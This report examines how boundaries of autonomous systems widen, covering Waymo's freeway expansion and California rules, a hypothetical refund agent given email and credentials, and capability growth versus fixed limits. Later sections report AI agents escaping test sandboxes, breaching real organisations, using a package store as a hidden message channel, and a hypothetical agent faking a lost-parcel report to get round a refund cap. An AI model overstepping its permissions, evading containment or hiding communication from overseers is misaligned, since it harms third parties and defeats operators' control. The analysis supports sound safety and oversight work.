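Companies rarely keep the boundary they first set. A robotaxi company wants to serve more roads, and a shop that trusts its refund agent may want it to answer email too. Each change exposes the system to conditions that the old evidence may not cover, so somebody has to decide how much new evidence to gather first, a process engineers call revalidation. Waymo took almost two years to expand onto freeways and still had problems.

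### Waymo's freeway expansion

Waymo first drove on freeways with specialists in the vehicle. It covered millions of freeway miles this way, in cars and heavy trucks, and spent a year increasing its freeway tests of passenger cars. Waymo then announced in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) that employees in Phoenix would start taking freeway trips in cars with nobody at the wheel.

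Employees and guests later also rode on freeways in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles on November 12, 2025, about 22 months after the Phoenix announcement. Riders who had opted in to new features got access first, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles and "comprehensive testing" as the basis for the launch, but gives no failure rates.

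Waymo removed the specialist while its passengers were still its own staff, and opened rides to the public later. This order protects passengers, because employees know they are trying something new and can report anything odd. It does less for road workers, who haven't agreed to take part in a test.

Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the launch that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Within a year, Waymo's cars had trouble with both construction and police activity.

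In April and May 2026, some Waymo robotaxis failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

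On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, one day short of a year after the public launch. It announced the ban on November 17.

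California's order applied only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states. According to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), the suspension affected five of the 13 areas where Waymo operated: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it had paused freeway rides in the other markets "to evaluate our performance". It continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, roughly as it had before 2024.

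### Did the staged approach work?

The staged approach limited the damage. Nobody was hurt in the November construction-zone incidents, and Waymo could withdraw from every freeway at once without stopping its service on city streets. But the approach did not show that the cars could handle construction zones. Waymo had named the hazard, driven millions of miles, found the fault in public service and tried to correct it. After Waymo returned, the cars drove into another closure.

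Waymo's overall safety record couldn't have settled the question. Waymo reports that across 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been. That may well be right, but its cars could still have a serious weakness in construction zones. The figure averages over all kinds of driving, and freeway construction zones probably account for a very small share of it. It also covers only crashes, so a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone isn't counted.

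The record also covers several versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's vehicles and software change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. After Waymo changed how its cars respond to cones and closed ramps, its earlier freeway miles were weak evidence of how the new version would respond. Waymo needed evidence from many construction zones, and a total of freeway miles could include very few.

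### What California requires

California rewrote its rules in April 2026, five months after the freeway launch. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver in the car, then without a driver, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The arithmetic in an earlier section implies that 50,000 miles can reveal common faults but cannot show that fatal crashes are rare.

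The manufacturer must also describe its safety case. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules for commercial deployment, lists five subjects that the safety case has to cover:

- functional safety, which concerns malfunctions
- the safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing has broken
- the safety of the artificial intelligence
- cybersecurity
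- operational safety

The California DMV doesn't ask manufacturers for all their evidence. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous", and that it wants manufacturers to explain how the evidence supports their argument. It prescribes no particular safety standard because no single one covers automated driving. The department can consult outside experts and ask for more information, but it largely judges a manufacturer's written argument about tests the manufacturer ran itself.

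A company that already has a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of these changes:

- a different SAE level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph above the permitted one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a listed restriction, such as a ban on driving in snow
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The application needs an updated safety case and test miles throughout the intended domain. For an ordinary light vehicle, the minimum is 25,000 miles, half as many as for the original permit. The company can't put the change into service until the DMV approves it. Freeways would have counted as a new type of road if Waymo had applied to add them under these rules.

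The rules have gaps. A car with a permitted maximum of 45 mph could go up to 60 on the same type of road without a new application, although it would have 78 percent more kinetic energy. The 25,000 miles must be spread throughout the domain, but the rules set no minimum number of construction zones or police traffic stops, so a company could meet the requirement with very little experience of the two situations that got Waymo banned. The safety case is supposed to cover such situations, so much depends on how closely the DMV reads it.

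A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, not the vehicle. Cities have much less say. Baron quotes state senator Dave Cortese, who objects that local officials can't regulate robotaxis. The new rules do require the manufacturer to send local authorities its operational design domain, its hours and a list of the public roads it will use.

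### Making a domain smaller

California can also shrink a domain after approving it. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, road types, speed, hours or permitted weather, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act immediately against an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft, defines this as a condition substantially likely to cause severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. Under this definition, the department could ban Waymo from freeways after incidents that injured no one.

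The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force while it waits. To have the restriction lifted, the company must show the department how it corrected the problem. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This requirement addresses the fault much more directly than a requirement for more miles would.

Some restrictions take effect much faster. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to declare an area off limits, for example around a fire, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The permitted streets can therefore change during a trip, so the safety argument has to cover how a car leaves an area that has just been closed.

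These powers are fairly new. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the freeway ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV. He also pointed out that a robotaxi company badly needs freeways to reach airports, so Waymo has a strong commercial reason to return to them quickly. That is a good argument for having someone other than Waymo decide when it returns.

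### A refund agent gets a mailbox

The online shop's refund agent can look up orders, issue refunds of up to $100 and message customers. Suppose that at first a clerk had to confirm every refund. In December the support manager is short of staff, so she makes three changes in one afternoon. She connects the agent to the shop's mailbox, gives it a credential (a password or digital key) for the warehouse system, and turns on automatic approval, so refunds no longer need the clerk's confirmation.

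She doesn't have to retrain the model or write any software. But each change affects the safety argument in a different way.

After the manager ticked a single box to give the agent a mailbox, nobody at the shop could list everything the agent can do. Besides sending email, it can now receive text from strangers, including instructions disguised as a supplier's invoice. Many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link, so the agent may be able to get into any account registered to the shop's address. If one of those accounts controls the payment service, the agent might be able to raise its own $100 limit.

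The credential lets the agent do whatever the warehouse system allows that login to do. The manager wants the agent to check whether a coat has come back, but if the warehouse has only one kind of staff login, the agent can also mark the coat as returned. Suppose the payment service refunds only goods that the warehouse has scanned back in. The agent can now create the record that the payment service relies on, so the shop can no longer claim that it won't refund goods it never received.

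Automatic approval lets more bad refunds through, but it adds no new actions and by itself leaves the maximum loss from refunds at $5,000 a day. If the agent wrongly approves one refund a day and the clerk catches four out of five, the shop pays one bad refund every five days. Without the clerk, it pays one every day. For actions with no cap, such as promises made in an email, the clerk may have been the only limit on losses.

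In many businesses, the manager, or whoever has access to the settings page, will decide whether to widen the agent's boundaries. Outside regulated fields such as medicine, she will seldom need approval from outside the company, and nobody will ask her to run 25,000 test refunds. Her company may require a security review, but the review is more likely to cover who holds which password than how often the agent makes a bad decision.

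### How people widen permissions in practice

Individual users often decide whether to widen a programming agent's boundaries. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask before it changes a file or runs a command, and the user can approve each action or tell it to stop asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users let the agent take all actions without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had completed about 750 sessions.

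Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise programming, because most changes to code are easy to undo. It would be less reasonable for the shop's mailbox, because nobody can take back an email once a customer has read it.

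The users who turned off approval had some evidence to support doing so. By the rule of three, someone who watched 750 sessions without a serious error could claim a failure rate below about 1 in 250 sessions. That is still weaker than the 1 in 1,000 that Bloomfield and Rushby call weak assurance. The estimate also assumes that the person noticed every error and that the model and the kind of work stayed the same. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it. Few of them probably wrote down what they tested or what would make them turn approval back on.

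Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73 percent of the agents' tool calls had a person involved in some way, and that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible. These estimates are rough because a Claude model classified the actions from limited information.

### Replacing the model under the same permissions

A boundary can stay the same while the system inside it changes. If the shop switches its agent to a newer model, the agent keeps the same tools, credential and $100 limit. The shop may not even have to decide to switch, because providers commonly offer a model name that always points to the latest version, as well as dated versions that stay fixed until the provider retires them.

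The shop should treat the switch to a new model as a change in its own right, both because it needs a new estimate of the error rate and because the list of permissions may be less well tested than it seems. Suppose the agent has always been allowed to change a delivery address, but the old model never did so in six months. The permission looks harmless in the logs. If the new model starts changing addresses whenever a customer mentions moving house, the permission will be tested for the first time on real customers' orders. It would be sensible to remove unused permissions before the switch.

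The shop can also compare the models cheaply by running both on the same past requests. Suppose that audits have put the old model's error rate at 3 percent, and that each model either grants or refuses a refund. On 1,000 recent requests, the models disagree 40 times. Staff check only those 40 and find that the old model was right in 15 and the new one in 25. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so:

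new error rate ≈ old error rate + (15 − 25)/1,000 = 3% − 1% = 2%

The result depends on how well the shop knew the old rate, and it covers only the refund decision. It can't show what the new model will do with the mailbox, because the past inbox contains no replies to emails the old model never sent. To learn that, the shop would have to run the new model in a test copy of its systems or have a clerk confirm its actions again for a while.

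California's list of changes that need a new application doesn't mention software updates, so robotaxis may be less far ahead here than they seem. A company must apply before it puts its driving software into a different make of car, but it can install a new version in the same car without applying. The California DMV rules do require the manufacturer to certify that it will update the software when necessary for safety. For cars that other people own or lease, the manufacturer must fully validate updates and make sure they are installed before the cars drive.

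There are good reasons for this. Requiring approval for every update would delay repairs for dangerous faults. The DMV also says manufacturers must refine the safety case throughout a system's life, and it can restrict a company whose update goes wrong. But the state still relies mainly on the company to revalidate its own software, as the shop's customers rely on the shop.

### The two cases side by side

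| | Adding freeways to a robotaxi service in California | Adding tools or automatic approval to the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company and the DMV, with the utilities commission overseeing the taxi service | A manager or user |
| Evidence an outsider requires | An updated safety case and 25,000 test miles, under the 2026 rules | Usually none |
| Who tries it first | Specialists, then employees, then some riders | Often every customer at once |
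| Time taken | About 22 months from Waymo's first announcement to public rides | An afternoon |
| New software or model, same boundary | No new application | No outside approval |
| Who can reverse it | The company or the DMV | The shop, or the provider by cutting off access |

The difference partly reflects what is at stake. A car at freeway speed can kill a road worker who never agreed to the risk, whereas a bad refund costs the shop up to $100, so it would be absurd to make the shop wait 22 months. But the settings page works in much the same way for a clinic, which may need to click no more boxes than the shop did to let its assistant renew prescriptions. The effort needed to make a change therefore doesn't indicate how much evidence the change requires.

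If the shop makes only an exposure claim, it also has much less to check than Waymo did. An engineer might be able to confirm the $5,000 daily limit in an afternoon by checking what the mailbox and the warehouse login give access to, but the manager skipped this step.

### 250 square miles in a week

Robotaxi companies sometimes expand quickly. On October 27, 2026, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles over the next week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is about ten times its whole service area in Las Vegas. In the announcement, Waymo tells riders that they can now reach the zoo in Nashville and another train station in the Bay Area, but gives no test results for the new streets.

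Technically, this kind of expansion resembles a change of permissions, because Waymo only has to move a boundary on the car's stored map. Most of the work was presumably done earlier, since Waymo says its driving system goes through a formal safety review before deployment. In California, a new area needs the DMV's approval unless the existing permit already includes it, and a permit can cover a larger area than the company chooses to serve. California's rules don't apply in Nashville or Orlando.

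The expansion also seems easier than the move to freeways. A residential street in Torrance has much the same speed limits, crossings and parked cars as one in a nearby suburb that Waymo already serves, so evidence from that suburb is fairly relevant to Torrance. A new district may have an odd junction or a street that floods, but engineers can compare the two places feature by feature and test the differences.

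For the refund agent, it's much harder to judge how far a new task is from an old one. A mailbox that receives customers' emails also receives password resets, legal threats and mail from anyone in the world. Reading a customer's email still seems similar to reading a customer's chat message, and the model may handle both equally well. A person would have to think about what else arrives in the mailbox to notice that adding email is more like putting a robotaxi on a new type of road than sending it to another suburb.

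Waymo often widens access gradually even within one city. It opened in Dallas in February 2026 to people on an interest list, and served nearly 150,000 of them before letting everyone in. It planned driverless tests on the city's freeways only after that. The shop could easily copy this by giving the agent the mailbox tool for 1 percent of its customers.

Some firms that run or supply AI agents do work this way. The canary rollouts that Bilal and colleagues describe follow the same principle, and an operator could also let an agent only read at first, then suggest changes, then make them. Anthropic published test results for its safeguards when it released Fable 5.1, the model it now allows to search code for security flaws. But a robotaxi company in California has to show somebody else its argument before it adds a type of road, whereas a business with an agent usually chooses whether to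 test, what counts as passing and whether anyone else sees the results.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators of other products have looked for a middle ground between requiring a new approval for every change and requiring none. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on plans for devices that use AI.

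A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will make and test each one, including the data it will use and the results the device must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

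Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, and it expects to retrain the software for a new camera. The plan might state which images the company will collect, how many cancers the new version must detect and what happens if it detects fewer. If the new version passes, the company can release it to doctors. The plan wouldn't cover retraining the software to look for eye disease instead, because the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

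The shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent. For example, it could decide in advance to raise the refund limit from $100 to $150 once staff have checked 3,000 refunds and found at most ten wrong. It could also decide to lower the limit again if a monthly check finds more than five errors in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the right ones depend on how much the shop can afford to lose. Planning ahead lets the manager set these thresholds in a quiet month rather than during the December rush.

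Such a plan works less well for replacing a general-purpose model, because the FDA expects planned changes to be specific, and a plan to adopt whatever the supplier releases next is not. The shop could instead specify the test and accept any model that passes. But a pass is weaker evidence if the shop keeps trying models until one passes. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the shop tries five unacceptable models, each on a fresh set of tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The plan should also limit the number of attempts or require a longer test after each failure.

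Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into use, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications, which is close to the FDA's idea.

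The Act also covers operators who change what a system is for. If the insurer started using its burst-pipe claim sorter to set the price of life insurance, a high-risk use under the Act, it would take on the legal duties of a provider, even if it had changed only the instructions and the data. These duties depend on the new use, however little technical work the change took. A settings page does not account for use in this way. The rule will have little force until the Act's postponed high-risk requirements start to apply.

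The rule is less clear when the provider replaces the model but leaves its permissions unchanged. If the clinic's assistant is high-risk and its provider planned for model replacements in the original assessment, a replacement may not count as a substantial modification. If the provider didn't plan for them, whether it counts depends on whether the new model affects the assistant's compliance, for instance by making its advice less accurate. The provider would have to test the new model to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

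## Does an unchanged envelope protect less as the model grows more capable?

A newer model behind the shop's refund agent will probably make better refund decisions. It may also be better at things the shop never meant it to do, such as finding a gap in the payment service. Whether the old limits still protect the shop depends on how the shop chose them.

### Derived limits and observed limits

Let s be the model's skill and E the operating envelope as the shop really built it, including any flaws. L(s, E) is the worst outcome that a model of skill s could bring about inside E, whether or not it would choose to. Assume that a more skilled model can do everything a less skilled one can. (A new model is occasionally worse at something, but nobody should count on that.) Then, if s₁ ≤ s₂:

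L(s₁, E) ≤ L(s₂, E) ≤ M(E)

M(E) is the worst outcome that any sequence of actions in the envelope E could produce, whoever chose the actions. The worst outcome a model can cause can't shrink as its skill rises, because a more capable model could repeat what a weaker one did. It also can't exceed M(E), because greater skill doesn't add actions to E.

The shop could get its limit by calculating M(E). Fifty refunds of $100 come to $5,000 a day, and that figure will still hold for next year's model. Or the shop could hire people to spend a month trying to make the agent misbehave, and find that it never wrongly paid out more than $300 a day. The $300 is an estimate of L(s, E) for the current model. A better model might wrongly pay out $4,000 a day under the same rules, so the shop should discard the $300 figure whenever it changes the model.

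Often only the observed figure is available. The true maximum for the clinic's assistant includes a patient's death, and nobody can list every sequence of actions on a company network with thousands of computers. In such cases people tend to reason from what models have failed to do so far, and that reasoning becomes outdated as models grow more capable.

### Two ways past a limit

The $5,000 figure can also be wrong, because the shop calculated it for the envelope it meant to build. If the enforcement has a flaw or the list of consequences is incomplete, M(E) is higher than the shop thinks. The mistake may never show up with a weak model, so the shop can go for years without losing money because of it.

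Suppose the payment service stops counting refunds after it receives a certain malformed request. An early model would find this flaw only by luck, but a model that can probe software systematically might find it in an afternoon. OpenAI classes roughly this ability as "Critical" in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

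A model can also get past a limit by combining permitted actions to do something nobody listed. Suppose the refund agent may report a parcel lost, which prompts the warehouse to send a free replacement, and may also correct a delivery address. By doing both, the agent can have a $900 coat sent to any address it chooses. The payment cap doesn't apply because no refund takes place. Every program works as intended, so there is no bug to fix. To prevent this, the shop has to notice the combination and withdraw one of the permissions.

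As sequences of actions get longer, they soon become too numerous for an engineer to check. A model can search them for useful combinations if it plans well, but not if it loses track after two steps.

### How fast is skill growing?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task that the model would probably complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

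Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that were hard enough to test it. METR warned in May that its task set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

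The doubling time is less noisy than any single figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, estimated a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 onward, with a possible acceleration from 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates from METR's data that the doubling time since late 2024 has been about 4.2 months.

AISI makes its own measurements of cybersecurity capability, using the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so these estimates are also uncertain for the longest tasks. Leaving out any one model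 changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Suppose an expert would need 40 hours to find the flaw in the payment service, and the current model can handle 5-hour tasks of that kind. The model would reach 40-hour tasks after three doublings. That gives the shop two years if each doubling takes 8 months, but only 14 months if each takes 4.7. AISI's estimate of the doubling time changed by that much in a single winter, so it is hard to predict how long an observed limit will last.

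There is evidence that such figures exaggerate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data on real research work inside AI companies. Models achieved 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. His extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models lagged on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

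This is a good reason to doubt that a model can do an employee's job, but a weaker reason to trust an envelope. An employee has to succeed most of the time, whereas a model trying to get past a limit has to succeed only once and may get many tries. A break-in also either works or doesn't, which makes it the kind of checkable task on which models are improving fastest. Judging by Naam's figures, though, real systems will probably be breached later than would be expected from the trend lines, because they are messier than test tasks.

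The rate of improvement may be changing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

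### The same networks, better models

AISI has also run successive models against the same simulated company networks, which is close to a direct test of what happens when E stays fixed and s rises. One network, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to take over. It is small and has no active defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy has much stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a route through it.

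| Network | Model | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to AISI, quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10. This suggests that an update can change what a model can do even when its name stays the same, though with so few runs the difference could also be luck.

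AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI published results showing that two models had solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the models as taking routes that the institute had not intentionally placed there. So a specialist government body underestimated the worst case when it reasoned from what models could do a few months earlier.

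Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and one of Windows' standard protections was off for technical reasons. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

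A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected parts of the network earlier than AISI intended. AISI had built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC had helped review the design. They still missed the opening, so the shop could miss a similar one.

Failure in a test is also weak evidence about the model that failed. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Three months later, the same model had taken over Zero Energy in every completed run. The two results don't conflict, because the targets differed and AISI's had that faulty router. But a company that had read only the earlier assessment might have concluded that good defences were enough.

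### Was the limit missing, or did the model get past it?

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models had broken into real organisations during tests. These incidents vary widely in how well they support the conclusion that models are outgrowing their boundaries, though people often cite them together as proof of it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had reached the internet and got into an organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the connection open, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). The models used basic techniques against real targets that they mostly took for part of the exercise.

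No model had to get past a limit here, because the limit existed only as a sentence in the instructions. M(E) was enormous from the start, and a considerably weaker model could have done the same thing. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that an envelope protects less as models grow more capable, and better evidence that a missing limit can go unnoticed. The earliest incident dates from April, the review took place in July, and only about one run in 23,500 revealed the problem.

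One of the three does illustrate an unlisted consequence. A model uploaded harmful software to a public registry that it believed was simulated. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had run the software. One belonged to a security company the model didn't know existed, and the model ended up with that company's credentials. A list of what the test could affect probably wouldn't have included this company.

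OpenAI's case is different because its agents really were isolated. In July, they were taking a cybersecurity test in sandboxes, or closed-off environments. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for other machines, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, they compromised it and caused an outage.

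Both routes appear in this sequence. Agents with access to a shared service used it as a message channel, a consequence nobody had listed, and later agents found a flaw in the software containing them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings along the way.

OpenAI let outside investigators check part of this, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, so their findings don't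 cover the warning signs in May.

The number of agents affects s. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from each other, so anyone estimating the risk of one sandbox would naturally have considered the skill of one agent. But hundreds of agents that pool their discoveries can do more than any of them alone. If copies of a model can leave each other messages, even through a package store, an operator should take s to be the skill of the whole group.

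OpenAI describes the model that did most of the work as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. Similar scale doesn't guarantee similar hacking ability, but it would have been a mistake to infer from that failure that models of GPT-5.6 Sol's size would stay inside other boundaries.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites further incidents from the same months, including one in the institute's testing and another in which, according to a press report, a Meta model hacked another company during a test. Ability was only part of the cause in each case, because the model also had to attempt the attack. OpenAI concluded that its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

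Anthropic itself drew the contrast with OpenAI, and it had an interest in doing so. But the two companies' accounts agree on the central point, that Anthropic's models used a path that was already open while OpenAI's models made one. An operator can prevent the Anthropic kind of failure by trying the connection before each test, but checking a sandbox beforehand protects much less against a flaw that nobody knows about.

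### What gets better with skill

A more capable model also makes fewer mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. The airline tests by Hong and colleagues, in which GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, fit this pattern. So the shop will probably lose less on an ordinary day with the newer model, even though the most it could lose in a day has increased.

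Whether the upgrade is worthwhile depends on how much the shop could lose in the worst case. Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrongly paid refunds from 3 percent to 1 percent. At 50 refunds of $100 a day, that saves $100 a day. If the agent could cost the shop $1 million by getting around the cap, the upgrade saves money on average as long as it raises the daily chance of such a breach by less than 1 in 10,000.

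The shop would see the savings from the upgrade within weeks. But it would need to observe 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a breach to confirm, by the rule of three, that the breach rate is below 1 in 10,000 a day. So the evidence the manager sees will nearly always favour the upgrade.

AI can help with enforcement too. AISI reports that defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding flaws, and the NCSC has published advice on how to do this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, which would be a cheap security test if a company could run the same effort on its own network. But public versions of these models have safeguards against cyberattacks, so a company may need special access to get that much help.

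Whether attackers or defenders gain more from increased capability probably depends on how much code enforces the restriction. The check in the payment service is only a few dozen lines long. A capable model can read all of it and an engineer can fix the flaws it finds, after which there may be none left for future models to find. A company network changes every week, and each change can add flaws. Defenders have to find every flaw that matters, while an attacking model needs only a few.

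Defenders do have the advantage of going first. The shop can use the strongest model it can get to attack a copy of the refund system before it connects any model to the real one. The result is still an observed limit, so the shop should repeat the exercise when a stronger model comes out.

### Which limits depend on skill?

A blocked connection and an absent one look the same from inside a sandbox, but a skilled model may find a flaw in the software that blocks a connection. If there is no connection, there is nothing to get past. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the internet off. If "off" meant that no path existed, a model that took over the entire simulated network still could not reach anything outside it.

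Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports NCSC advice that includes two kinds of measure. Removing internet access from systems that don't need it works however skilled the model is. How much it helps to fix flaws within hours instead of days depends on how fast attackers find them.

Limits on time and budget fall in between. GPT-6 Astra's median run against Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. A 24-hour limit would have stopped most of the older model's runs but less than half of the newer one's.

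The limits marked "no" in the table hold only for the harm they directly restrict, and only if someone has checked that they are in place.

| Limit | Does it depend on the model's skill? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap in a payment service that the agent can't alter | No | A cleverly worded request for $101 is still over $100 |
| No network connection | No | There is no software to defeat |
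| A closed list of answers | No | The model can still choose only from the list |
| Keeping records off every system the agent can reach | Partly | The agent can't read them, but a skilled model may infer some of their contents |
| Time or token budget | Partly | A better model gets more done within the same budget |
| Sandbox or firewall | Yes | A model may find a flaw that nobody knew about |
| Permissions that seem harmless one at a time | Yes | A model that plans further ahead can find harmful combinations |
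| A second model that checks requests | Yes | A more skilled model may find wording that the checker misses |
| A person who approves each action | Yes | The person may not follow a complicated plan, or the model may be persuasive |
| "No model has managed it in tests" | Yes | The next model may manage it |

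## Do more capable models respect the limits they are given?

A model that could get around the shop's refund cap might never try. The worst case L(s, E) in the previous section does not account for this. If more capable models were also much less willing to overstep, the shop might be safer with a newer model, even though its worst possible day would cost more.

Suppose the refund agent has made its 50 refunds for the day and a customer with a torn coat is still waiting. The agent could ask her to come back tomorrow, or it could falsely report her parcel lost to get her a free replacement. The false report would finish the job and please the customer but defeat the purpose of the cap.

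### Two hypotheses

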